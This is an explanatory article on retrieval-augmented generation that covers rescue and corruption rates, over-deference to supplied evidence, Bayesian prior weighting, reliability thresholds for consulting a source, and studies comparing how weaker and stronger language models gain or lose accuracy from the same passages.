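# Why the same supplied evidence helps some language models and harms others

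## What can happen when evidence is added to a model's prompt?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts using a very large body of writing. The weights end up holding a good deal of factual information, so a model can name the capital of France without looking it up. Researchers call what a model can answer from its weights alone its parametric knowledge ("parameters" is another word for weights). They measure it with closed-book questions, in which the model gets only the question. Its closed-book accuracy is the share it answers correctly.

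Developers often include supplied evidence in the prompt along with the question. Supplied evidence is any text that is there to inform the answer, such as a search result, a page from a company handbook, the output of a calculator or a set of guidelines. The most common way to automate adding evidence is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component uses the question to fetch passages from a collection and adds them to the prompt before the model answers.

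Adding a passage of evidence to the prompt can correct one model's answer but lead another model to answer incorrectly when it would have been right without the passage.

### Why developers turned to retrieval

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the technique its name. Lewis and colleagues argued that when a model relies on its weights alone, it is hard to revise what it has memorised or see where an answer came from, and that such models sometimes "hallucinate", producing fluent statements with no basis in fact. They connected BART, a text generator with about 400 million parameters, to an index of 21 million short Wikipedia passages. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, this system gave the exact answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for T5, a model with 11 billion parameters and no documents.

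The most persuasive demonstration concerned facts that change. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leadership posts whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each one. With a 2016 copy of Wikipedia, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly. With a 2018 copy and no retraining, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. Accuracy fell to 12% when it used the 2018 copy to name the 2016 leaders, and to 4% when it used the 2016 copy to name the 2018 leaders. A system that answers from whatever documents it has will pick up outdated facts as well as new ones.

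In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) tested whether giving chatbots retrieved documents reduces invented facts. Raters from the researchers' own laboratory read 100 replies from each of several chatbots and marked whether any part was factually incorrect. They found errors in 68.2% of the replies from BART alone, and in 7.9% to 21.5% of the replies from versions with retrieval. That is a large improvement, even allowing for in-house raters. But increasing the number of retrieved documents from five to 25 raised the error rate from 7.9% to 19.8% in one version and from 17.0% to 21.5% in another.

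The early case for retrieval was strong, and developers have since used it as a safety measure as well as to improve accuracy. But that case was based on models that were small by today's standards and had little parametric knowledge to lose. Lewis and colleagues themselves warned that Wikipedia, or any other source, would probably never be entirely factual.

### One question, four kinds of context

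In *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, "What educational institution did George H.W. Bush attend?" With no passage in the prompt, the model correctly answered Yale University. When a passage is added, the model's answer depends on the passage.

Suppose the search component finds a passage containing the answer, in this case a line of biography that mentions Bush's degree from Yale. The passage doesn't help GPT-3.5, which already answers correctly without it, but it could help a model that doesn't.

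The search component found a passage about the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, which is on the campus of Texas A&M University. The passage may be entirely true, and it mentions the right person and the right kind of institution, but it doesn't contain the answer. Given this passage, GPT-3.5 switched its answer to Texas A&M.

Now suppose the passage is about Norman stonework and contains nothing that could pass for an answer. The model should ignore it, but whether it does can depend on its instructions. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, told a small Llama model to answer only from the context and then supplied true but off-topic passages. The model declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it got 83.7% right when it had no passages and was allowed to use its own knowledge. The test used only 37 distinct questions, but such a consistent result leaves little doubt that the instruction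 led this model to decline.

The last case is a passage with a wrong answer, such as the line of biography with "Yale" changed to "Princeton". Researchers make such swaps to build test passages, and real collections also contain many errors. The model can keep its own answer, Yale, or give the passage's answer, Princeton, but it has no other source to check.

The names for these kinds vary from paper to paper, which causes some confusion. *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (Li, Rawat and colleagues, 2022) calls a passage relevant only if it logically entails an answer. It divides irrelevant passages into "hard" ones, on the same topic as the question, and "easy" ones, on another topic, and it calls passages with a swapped-in false answer counterfactual. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how models use context, has only three labels: gold, conflicting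 and irrelevant. Two of its datasets test different things under the label "irrelevant". In one, the label means an unrelated fact picked at random. In the other, it means the most relevant paragraph that lacks the answer, taken from the Wikipedia page that contains it.

Evidence that is related to a question but doesn't answer it can do more harm than evidence that doesn't address the question at all. In *CLADE* (2026), three mid-sized models gave wrong answers about 16 to 20 percentage points more often with pages that mentioned only a broader family, not the exact item, than with pages that had no information on the subject, although part of that gap existed before the models saw any page. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) includes an intermediate "partial" condition for questions that take several steps to answer, in which passages come from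 documents that are relevant to the question but lack the final answer.

### Four transitions and two rates

When a model answers the same question once without the evidence and once with it, each answer can be right or wrong, so there are four possible results.

- **Right to right.** GPT-3.5 could already place Chicago in the United States, and still could after reading about a sanatorium there.
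- **Wrong to right.** It named Stanford as the university of the novelist Ellen Litman, then corrected this to Pittsburgh when Maekawa and colleagues supplied her biography.
- **Right to wrong.** Bush moved from Yale to Texas A&M.
- **Wrong to wrong.** Had the model gone on naming Stanford with Litman's biography in front of it, that would be an example.

Two rates follow from these counts. The rescue rate is the share of the questions a model gets wrong without evidence that it gets right with it:

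rescue rate = wrong-to-right ÷ (wrong-to-right + wrong-to-wrong)

The corruption rate is the share of the questions it gets right without evidence that it gets wrong with it:

corruption rate = right-to-wrong ÷ (right-to-wrong + right-to-right)

Note that the denominators differ. Only a question the model had wrong can be rescued, and only one it had right can be corrupted.

Most evaluations report neither rate. They report accuracy before and after, and this can conceal nearly everything of interest. Here are two invented models, each answering 100 questions:

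| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right without evidence | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong to right | 5 | 24 |
| Right to wrong | 1 | 20 |
| Right with evidence | 64 | 64 |
| Rescue rate | 12.5% | 60% |
| Corruption rate | 1.7% | 33.3% |

The two models have the same accuracy figures, but Model A barely used the documents, while Model B used them heavily and got some questions wrong as a result. They therefore need opposite fixes. If someone could withhold the evidence on exactly the questions where it does harm, Model B's accuracy would reach 84 and Model A's only 65.

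In real models, added evidence corrects some answers and corrupts others. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) found that retrieval turned a version of GPT-3 from wrong to right on 17% of questions and from right to wrong on 10%. Accuracy rose by only seven points, though the result changed on more than a quarter of the questions. The corruption rate must be higher than 10%, because it counts only questions the model answered correctly without retrieval. Retrieval quality explains much of the difference between the two groups. The top document contained a correct answer for 88% of the rescued questions but only 14% of the corrupted ones.

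It does not explain all of it, since that 14% is not zero. An earlier study, *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020), found that even "oracle" passages, chosen because they should contain the fact, made the output worse in 3.6% of cases and better in 34.0%. Newer models can do better when the evidence is good. In *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026), a test on Mexican regulations, the right text raised accuracy from 16–36% to 97–100%, and no right answer became wrong. This shows that the rescue rate can approach 100%, but it is weak evidence about corruption, because there were few right answers to lose and every passage in that comparison contained what the model needed.

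One complication in any such count is chance. Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so an answer may change between two runs for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Fasolino checked for this by running identical prompts twice. The wording matched in 88.4% of cases, and the number of correct answers went from 115 to 114. Without such a check, some of the apparent rescues and corruptions may be noise.

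Added evidence can also lead a model to refuse to answer. Fasolino's model could name Colin Kaepernick's football team without any documents, but replied "Not enough information" when given them. In accuracy scores, this counts as a change from right to wrong, just as naming the wrong team would, although for many purposes a refusal is a much milder fault. Refusal rates vary widely between models. When Pagadala and colleagues supplied passages that were on topic but didn't contain the answer, Google's Gemma declined to answer 57.8% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 0.6%.

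Kawada and Kellis (2026) found in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* that the same evidence can improve weaker models and harm stronger ones, because whether rescues (wrong answers made right) outnumber corruptions (right answers made wrong) depends on how many answers the model had right to begin with, as well as on the rates of rescue and corruption.

### Over-deference, under-use and distraction

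The transitions record what happened to an answer. They don't record why, and a right answer can go wrong for more than one reason.

Over-deference is giving up a correct answer because the supplied evidence contains a different one. Kawada and Kellis give the example of a calculator that reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127. A model that would have answered 127 unaided, but answers 137 after seeing the calculator's output, has deferred too much. The error is easy to miss because the last digit is correct, so the quickest check doesn't catch it.

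In the reverse case, under-use, a model keeps a wrong answer even though the evidence contains the right one. Pagadala and colleagues describe an employee who asks a search assistant to recheck a refund rule that it got wrong. The assistant may find the policy, read it and repeat its mistake. In their tests, the prompt always included passages with the right answer, but Nemotron's accuracy was 16.1 points lower when the conversation also contained its own earlier wrong answer, stated confidently.

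Distraction is an error caused by supplied material that is irrelevant and offers no rival answer. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) pairs the question of when Abraham Lincoln was born with a passage giving the birth date of his son Robert, 1 August 1843. A model that answers "1843" has mistaken the son's birth year for the father's. The Bush and Texas A&M error is of the same kind. The boundary between distraction and over-deference is not perfectly sharp, because a passage may include a wrong answer labelled as a misconception, and a model may still give that answer.

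Over-deference and distraction both turn right answers wrong, while under-use leaves wrong answers wrong. Many answers also stay wrong because the evidence didn't contain the right one, which is not under-use. Reducing under-use tends to increase over-deference, because a model that accepts documents more readily will also accept more bad ones. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) describes earlier methods as having made this trade, reducing "rigid adherence to parametric knowledge" but increasing "blind acceptance of flawed contexts", and offers its own method as a way to avoid it.

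### Faithfulness and truth

An answer is faithful if the supplied documents support it, and true if it matches the world. People who build retrieval systems often treat the two as the same, which is harmless as long as the documents are right.

A model can follow the supplied evidence and still give a false answer. Li and colleagues asked which rock group Dave Gilmour and Roger Waters belonged to, and supplied a passage in which the Rolling Stones had replaced Pink Floyd. An ordinary T5 model answered Pink Floyd. After the researchers' special training, it answered the Rolling Stones, which they counted as a success even though the answer is false. Their reasoning is sensible enough. Facts change, retraining is expensive, and a model can't be kept up to date unless a relevant document can override its memory.

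This also happens when nobody has altered the evidence. One of Shuster and colleagues' chatbots described Thierry Henry as the current manager of the French club Monaco. The reply was faithful to the copy of Wikipedia that the system searched, but that copy was out of date because Henry had since left the job.

The distinction also matters for how researchers score models. For conflicting passages, the main score in CUB gives a model full marks for producing the answer that the passage promotes. If the passage puts Barack Obama's birthplace in France, "France" earns the mark and "Hawaii" does not. This is a reasonable measure of whether a model uses its context, but a poor guide to whether its answer should be believed. *Listen to the Context* (2025), a study of climate questions, measures the two separately by checking each claim in an answer against the passages the model received and against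 the wider body of knowledge they came from. The second check still depends on the quality of that body of knowledge.

Disagreement between a model and a document also doesn't show which of them is wrong. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) uses the term "context-memory conflict" for any case where the context contradicts what the model learned in training, whichever is correct. Following the document corrects the error about Litman but creates the one about Pink Floyd. Greater faithfulness to documents therefore makes a model more accurate only if the documents are right more often than the model was on questions where the two disagree.

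## How can identical evidence raise one model's accuracy and lower another's?

Part of the answer is arithmetic. Let G stand for a model's closed-book accuracy. The rescue rate applies to the share of questions the model had wrong, 1 − G, and the corruption rate to the share it had right, G. So:

net change in accuracy = (1 − G) × rescue rate − G × corruption rate

Suppose a set of documents corrects 40% of the answers any model would otherwise get wrong (the rescue rate) and spoils 10% of those it would get right (the corruption rate). A model that gets 30% of the questions right on its own gains 25 percentage points (0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.1). A model that gets 90% right loses five (0.1 × 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.1), because it has few errors to correct and many right answers to lose. The documents lower a model's accuracy if its accuracy without them is above the rescue rate divided by the sum of the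 two rates, which is 80% here.

Documents that helped one model may harm a more accurate replacement. At a closed-book accuracy of 90%, the documents help only if the rescue rate is more than nine times the corruption rate. At 99%, it must be more than 99 times the corruption rate. A better model may also have a lower corruption rate, in which case the documents can still help.

In *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026), retrieval improved average answer quality on all three question sets. But on HotpotQA, where questions need facts from more than one document, it made over 30% of answers worse.

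In Fasolino's test, the small Llama model was about six points less accurate overall with passages from an untampered search than with no passages. On eight questions where the search had missed the answer, the model was right without passages and wrong with them. The drop is partly due to the instruction to answer only from the passages.

The net-change formula is true by definition, so it can't explain why two models given the same document have different rescue and corruption rates. Explaining that requires an account of how evidence affects a model's answer.

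### How evidence changes a model's answer

Kawada and Kellis start from the fact that a model doesn't hold just one answer. Before it reads any evidence, it gives some probability to every answer it could write. For 4 × 28 + 15 it might give most of the probability to 127, a little to 137 and almost none to 512. When a document or a tool proposes an answer, these probabilities shift, and Kawada and Kellis describe the shift with two numbers. The prior weight is the fraction of the model's earlier preference that survives. The push is the boost that the evidence gives to the proposed answer. Their equation uses odds, the ratio of the proposed answer's probability to that of some alternative:

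log odds after = prior weight × log odds before + push

Two models can be equally sure of the true answer, read equally strong evidence against it, and still give different answers if they weight their priors differently. Suppose both favour the true answer over a false one by 100 to 1, and a document proposing the false answer multiplies that answer's odds by 20. In a model with a prior weight of 1, the true answer still leads by 5 to 1. In a model with a prior weight of 0.5, the original lead shrinks to its square root, 10 to 1, so the document puts the false answer ahead by 2 to 1.

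A low prior weight also makes it easier for a document with the true answer to correct a model that favours a false one. Whether the low weight helps or hurts therefore depends on how reliable the model's own answers are, which is why closed-book accuracy matters so much.

### What a rational reader would do

Bayes' rule, the standard way to combine an existing belief with new evidence, gives the correct values for the prior weight and the push. The prior weight should be exactly 1, so that what the reader already knew is neither discounted nor counted twice. The push should depend on how often the source is right and how likely it is to give this particular answer when it is wrong.

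How much weight an answer deserves depends on how its source's errors are distributed, as well as on how often the source is right. For example, a calculator might be right 80% of the time. If its errors are spread evenly across 999 wrong numbers, seeing it display a number should multiply the odds that the number is correct by about 4,000, because a random error would rarely produce that number. If it displays the same wrong number every time it fails, seeing that number should multiply the odds by only 4.

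So a large push can be reasonable. Kawada and Kellis measured large pushes, with medians from 7 to 36 in natural-logarithm units, depending on the model and on how the evidence was supplied. Even a push of 7 units multiplies the odds by about 1,100.

When a question has only two possible answers, a source that contradicts the model should change its answer only if the source is more likely to be right than the model is. *Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) tests models on this rule. For example, a source that is right 75% of the time should overturn an answer held with 70% confidence but not one held with 80%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, made the correct decision 64% of the time. After training on pairs of better and worse responses, it reached 84%, and the more confident it was, the more reliable a source had to be to change its answer. An off-the-shelf model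 may therefore apply the rule badly, but a model can learn something close to it, at least when the prompt states how reliable the source is.

### How much of the prior survives

Kawada and Kellis ran more than ten million trials on twelve models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families. The questions came from eight domains: arithmetic, word problems, systems of equations, logical constraints, physics, molecular sequences, quantum mechanics and genetics. For each question, they measured what the model answered alone, whether it could judge a proposed answer, and what it answered when the same proposal was presented as a user's remark or a tool's output. Comparing these measurements showed that a model may correctly reject an answer when asked to judge it but still use it when answering the question.

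The prior weight is measured by showing a model various wrong answers to the same arithmetic problem and comparing the probabilities before and after. A model may initially favour the truth much more strongly over one wrong answer than over another, and the prior weight is the fraction of that difference that remains after it sees the proposed answer. A rational reader would keep all of the difference, giving a weight of 1. The nine models tested on arithmetic had weights between 0.20 and 0.65, and the weight was lower for a tool's output than for a user's remark. Across 51 combinations of model and domain outside arithmetic, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.69.

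Every model gave too little weight to its own view, and the standard errors on arithmetic were below 0.02. But in the arithmetic trials, Kawada and Kellis turned off the models' extended reasoning and told them to reply with only the answer. The weights describe quick answers from fairly small open models, and a model that works through the problem first might well give its own view more weight.

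The same habit may also appear when models choose experiments and then receive the results. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tested whether models in this setting cling to prior knowledge or overreact to new data. The models showed no entrenchment, and the first batch of data seemed to overwrite most of their prior beliefs. This evidence is indirect, since those beliefs were inferred from the models' choices and from another model's reading of their reasoning.

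In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told them the choice and accuracy of another, fictitious model. The models gave contradictory advice more weight than an ideal Bayesian observer would. But Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in only 13.1% when the prompt displayed it. A model can therefore give too little weight to what it learned in training and too much to its own earlier answer when that answer is visible. That may be why Nemotron, in the tests by Pagadala and colleagues, so often repeated its earlier mistake even when the prompt contained the right passage.

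The equation also predicts how several pieces of evidence combine. If each one halves the weight of the prior, two leave a quarter of it. Kawada and Kellis tested pairs of messages and found that the second acted on the probabilities left by the first, and that a second message agreeing with the first added less than the first had. The prediction failed for word-for-word repeats, which the models largely discounted, although a separate message making the same claim still counted.

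### Why a model's own mistakes persuade it most

If a model's prior still affects its answer after it reads the evidence, then an answer proposed in the evidence needs less support when the model already gives it a high probability. The model is therefore most likely to adopt wrong answers that it might have given without the evidence.

Kawada and Kellis tested this by sampling each model's unaided answers to an arithmetic problem and finding its most common mistake. They then proposed either that mistake or a wrong number that the model had never produced but that was about as far from the correct answer. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own typical mistake 65.4% of the time and the other wrong numbers 6.4% of the time. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters accepted their own mistakes 99% of the time and the others about 65%. The gap was narrow in the smaller Qwen models because they accepted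 almost anything.

In most of these cases, the evidence confirmed an existing error rather than overturning a right answer. On 77% to 96% of the questions where a model had a stable favourite mistake, depending on the model, it already gave that mistake a higher probability than the right answer. A count of transitions would record these cases as wrong to wrong. Shared errors can therefore do a good deal of harm without raising the corruption rate, because the model misses the correction that a better source would have supplied.

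A Bayesian reader would also accept a plausible answer more readily than an implausible one, so doing this is not irrational in itself. But that reader would give the answer less weight if its source was prone to the same mistake. Another language model might be prone to the errors a language model typically makes, while a faulty calculator has no particular tendency to produce them.

There is fairly strong evidence that language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time in the smaller group, compared with 33% expected by chance, and 42% of the time in the larger group, compared with about 13% by chance. The overlap was greater between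 models from the same company. It was also greater between more accurate models, even after allowing for shared companies and designs.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a still higher figure, with models that missed a question picking the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Errors in a test's answer key would also make good models agree on a "wrong" answer, so figures like these may be somewhat too high, but such errors are unlikely to account for most of the effect.

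Errors can also overlap when the source fails on the same questions as the model, whether or not the two give the same wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and a source answers 80. If their failures are unrelated, the source will be right on about 24 of the 30 questions the model missed. If all the source's failures fall among those 30, it can correct only ten of them, but it will also be right on all 70 questions the model answered correctly. This overlap makes a source less useful to a model that defers selectively, but also less harmful to one that defers indiscriminately.

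A source's accuracy therefore doesn't fully predict its effect on a given model. For the same reason, as Kawada and Kellis point out, tests that replace a tool's output with an arbitrary wrong number can miss the most damaging kind of fault.

### How reliable does a source have to be?

Suppose a source is right with probability r. Let P+ be the model's accuracy after it sees a correct candidate answer, and P− its accuracy after it sees a wrong one. With the source, its accuracy is:

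r × P+ + (1 − r) × P−

Consulting the source helps if this exceeds G. Setting the two equal and solving for r gives the reliability threshold, which is how often the source must be right before consulting it improves this model on this kind of question:

reliability threshold = (G − P−) ÷ (P+ − P−)

The derivation assumes that a correct candidate leaves the model more accurate than a wrong one, and that the model treats the source the same way however reliable it really is. Here are two invented models, each consulting a source that is right 80% of the time:

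| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone (G) | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy after a correct candidate (P+) | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy after a wrong candidate (P−) | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy with the source | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Reliability threshold | 0.14 | 0.89 |

A correct candidate raises the stronger model's accuracy by only five points, while a wrong one lowers it by 40, so overall accuracy falls even though correct candidates are four times as common. For the weaker model, a correct candidate adds 60 points and a wrong one subtracts ten, so even a source that is right only 15% of the time would improve its accuracy.

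If a model always gives the source's answer, its P+ is 1 and its P− is 0, so its threshold equals its own accuracy. It therefore gains from any source more accurate than itself and loses from any less accurate one.

Feng, Huang and Poria (2026) derive the same threshold from different quantities in *BaRe-Mem*, a system that helps a model decide when to consult other models. They describe a model by its accuracy without advice, its accuracy with trustworthy advice, and the accuracy it loses when the advice is bad. Rewritten in terms of G, P+ and P−, their formula is identical. They also conclude that a stronger model needs more trustworthy evidence before consulting helps.

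Their experiments show that the crossover can happen but doesn't always. Qwen3-14B scored 66.5% alone on a set of harder tasks, mostly general knowledge, science and reasoning, and 69.8% when it could read other models' answers. The researchers then replaced some of those answers with fluent but wrong ones. With a quarter replaced, its accuracy fell to 65.6%, below its score alone, and with all of them replaced it fell to 50.6%. On another set, made up of school mathematics, programming and questions about a supplied text, the model scored 72.9% alone and never fell below that, even when every replaceable answer was misleading. The model was therefore less easily harmed on the set where it was more accurate alone. Perhaps it can work out or look up the answers to these tasks, and so has less need to rely on other models. Whatever the reason, a high G raises the threshold only if wrong candidates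 substantially reduce accuracy.

### Where help turns into harm

Kawada and Kellis estimated how P+, P− and G change as questions get easier for a model. For this estimate, the wrong candidates were near misses, the true answer plus one, such as 128 for 127. A near miss raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6% where the models almost never found the answer alone. Where they were usually right alone, it lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 22.4% in one group of trials and from 100% to 40.8% in another.

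A wrong answer can help because it pushes a model toward the proposed number and, to some extent, toward nearby numbers, including the true one. That makes 128 a good hint for a model whose guess would otherwise be far off. The damage to right answers carries over to other kinds of evidence more readily than the help does, because a passage that gives the wrong university for George H.W. Bush doesn't bring a model closer to Yale in any comparable sense.

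In eight of the nine models, near misses stopped helping and started to hurt at a single point, which the table gives as the share of unaided attempts that were right. The table also shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, under two simple policies compared with consulting the source only where it helps. These losses are for a source that is right 80% of the time and otherwise produces near misses.

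| Model | Prior weight | Near misses start to hurt at | Cost of always consulting | Cost of never consulting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.31 | 27% | 8.1 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.50 | no single point | 1.7 | 19.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.64 | 36% | 2.8 | 28.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.30 | 44.5% | 3.1 | 29.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.51 | 44.5% | 9.5 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.20 | 16% | 4.5 | 26.9 |
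| Qwen3-8B | 0.22 | 19% | 5.4 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.34 | 47% | 0.0 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.38 | 47% | 1.1 | 35.3 |

In some models, even correct candidates lowered accuracy on easier questions. Gemma-4-31B, for instance, did worse with a correct candidate than with none on questions where its unaided accuracy was above 55%. Its reliability threshold on those questions is above 1, so no source of this kind could be reliable enough to help.

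The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information can't, on average, make a Bayesian reader worse off if the reader has a correct view of the source. So when evidence lowers a model's expected accuracy, the fault lies in how the model rates its own answers or how it combines them with the evidence. Kawada and Kellis put the largest such loss at 26 points for Gemma-4-31B and 21 for Llama-3.1-8B.

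### Why no rule about the source is enough

In many systems, the decision to use a source depends only on the source itself. A developer might approve any database that is right at least 70% of the time. Under this rule, both of the invented models above would use the 80% source, and the stronger model's accuracy would fall by four points. Raising the cutoff to 90% would avoid that loss, but the weaker model would miss a 46-point gain. No single cutoff is right for both models, because one has a threshold below 80% and the other has a threshold above it.

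The same problem arises within one model, because its threshold varies by question. If a source's reliability lies between the thresholds for two groups of questions, always consulting it loses accuracy on one group and never consulting it loses accuracy on the other. Kawada and Kellis prove that, in this case, any rule that ignores the model's competence does worse than one that compares the source's reliability with a threshold set by that competence.

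Always consulting a source can still work quite well, however, even when it is worse than the best rule. For the source that was right 80% of the time, always consulting beat never consulting in all nine models, usually by a wide margin. Qwen3-14B lost no accuracy compared with the best rule, since its threshold never rose above 0.68. On these figures, a developer who can't estimate competence question by question, and must choose between always and never using a decent source, should always use it.

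That conclusion depends on which questions people ask. The table's figures give equal weight to every level of competence from 10% to 90%, but few questions fall in that range for a strong model. Of the first 6,000 arithmetic problems, only 55 did for Gemma-4-31B, which got nearly all the rest right. When Kawada and Kellis extended their estimates to the full range of problems, never consulting the source became the better policy, but only for Gemma-4-31B. As the net-change formula implies, a model that is nearly always right has little to gain from a source that is wrong a fifth of the time.

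These results measure competence for each model on each question, rather than ranking whole models by their scores. Kawada and Kellis had each model attempt each problem 48 times, used half the attempts to select problems of medium difficulty, and used the other half to estimate how often the model got each one right. A model that always answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and always misses the other 40 has the same closed-book accuracy as one with a 60% chance on every question, but evidence may affect the two very differently.

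The overall ranking can be misleading, as the Qwen models show. On a problem the model gets right 30% of the time, a near miss lowers accuracy for Qwen3-4B but raises it for the much larger Qwen3-32B.

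## Is it simply that weak models gain from evidence and strong models lose?

Kawada and Kellis measured competence question by question, but a developer usually has to choose between whole models. For whole models, the net-change formula suggests that weak models gain from evidence and strong models lose. Several research groups have given the same documents to models of different sizes and strengths, mostly on medical questions, and their results support only part of this claim.

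### Where the rule holds

The best evidence that larger models lose more comes from a study of a phone app for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. The app, described in *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026), searches 87 clinical guideline documents and adds the three closest passages to the prompt of Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model that runs on the phone. Ren used 1,209 questions from HealthBench, a test for which physicians wrote the marking criteria. An answer gains credit for each criterion it meets and loses credit for each listed fault, and the maximum score is 1. Adding the passages lowered the score by 0.01 for a model with 4 billion parameters and by 0.10 for one with 33 billion.

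The larger models lose more partly because they start with higher scores. Without passages, the 4B model scored about 0.05 and models of around 30B scored about 0.26. But the larger model also lost a bigger share of its score, well over a third compared with about a fifth for the 4B model. The loss doesn't keep growing with size. A Qwen model with 397 billion parameters scored 0.16 with the passages, and Ren puts the largest models between 0.19 and 0.23 without them, which makes its loss 0.03 to 0.07. This comparison is rough because the Qwen model comes from another family.

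The app's results support only half of the rule, because the weak model didn't gain from the passages. On a second set of questions, 312 cases written by Kenyan nurses, the 4B model covered 33% of the key facts without passages and 28% with them.

The best evidence for the other half, that weaker models gain more, comes from a test on oral cancer. For *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 questions on the German guideline for the disease and asked five models to answer them with and without passages from the guideline. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded each answer from 1 to 5 against a reference answer. It was not told which model had written the answer or whether that model had been given the passages.

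| Model | Without guideline | With guideline | Gain | Gain on 25 further questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 0.86 | 1.20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 0.72 | 1.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 0.36 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

The weaker models gained more from the evidence, but no model did worse with it. All five finished within 0.14 points of one another, near the top of the scale, so the stronger ones may have gained less only because they had less room to improve. On the 25 further questions, four of the models gained almost the same amount, and GPT-5 gained less.

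Conditions here were close to ideal, since the questions came from the guideline itself and the search component placed the relevant section among its top five passages 92% of the time. The grading is less reliable. Vollmer and colleagues checked the automated grader against three experts, but the experts could tell 98.5% of the time which answers had used the guideline, so they and the grader may share a bias toward those answers. Even so, the drop in fabricated or false claims is hard to dismiss. With the guideline, the share of answers in which the grader found such claims fell from 64% to 4% for Qwen3-Next and from 28% to 4% for GPT-5. A strong model with little accuracy to gain may still make fewer fabricated or false claims when it has the right text.

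A third study comes close to isolating the effect of prior knowledge. MedGemma 4B is a version of Google's Gemma 3 4B with further medical training, so the two models are the same size and differ mainly in what they know. Buskila (2026), in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, gave both models 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with and without passages from the answer explanations of a different exam. With the passages, accuracy rose from 46.4% to 47.3% for Gemma and fell from 53.3% to 51.4% for MedGemma. Neither change is statistically significant, but the published counts behind them are informative, and the two rates in the table are calculated from those counts.

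| | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Right without passages | 591 | 678 |
| Wrong to right | 156 | 124 |
| Right to wrong | 145 | 148 |
| Right with passages | 602 | 654 |
| Rescue rate | 22.9% | 20.8% |
| Corruption rate | 24.5% | 21.8% |

The two models have nearly the same rates. With exactly Gemma's rates, MedGemma would have lost about 30 questions overall, close to the 24 it did lose. Its greater knowledge is therefore enough to turn a small gain into a small loss, even if it handles the passages no differently. Repeated runs agreed at least 99% of the time, so the passages caused nearly all of these changes. Buskila didn't measure how relevant the passages were, and many passages may have been of little use, given so many changes in both directions.

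### Weak models that lose

The smallest models have the most errors to correct, so they would gain the most from evidence if nothing else mattered. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) tested four models with between 360 million and 7 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions. Each model first answered every question without passages, and its answers determined which questions counted as known or unknown for that model. The models then answered again, either with ordinary search results or with a passage guaranteed to contain the answer.

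Because of the split, the results give rescue and corruption rates directly. Net changes are in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages. Pandey reports the net change of +4.2 for the 7B model with the answer passage. The other figures in the last column are calculated with the same formula.

| Model | Right alone | Rescue, search | Corruption, search | Net change | Rescue, answer passage | Corruption, answer passage | Net change |
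|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 1.3 | 0.0 | 100.0 | −1.3 | 0.0 | 100.0 | −1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0 | 4.6 | 64.0 | −1.6 | 10.0 | 57.0 | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.6 | 6.2 | 53.6 | −1.9 | 12.8 | 45.6 | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.5 | 8.0 | 51.2 | −2.9 | 14.6 | 41.6 | +4.2 |

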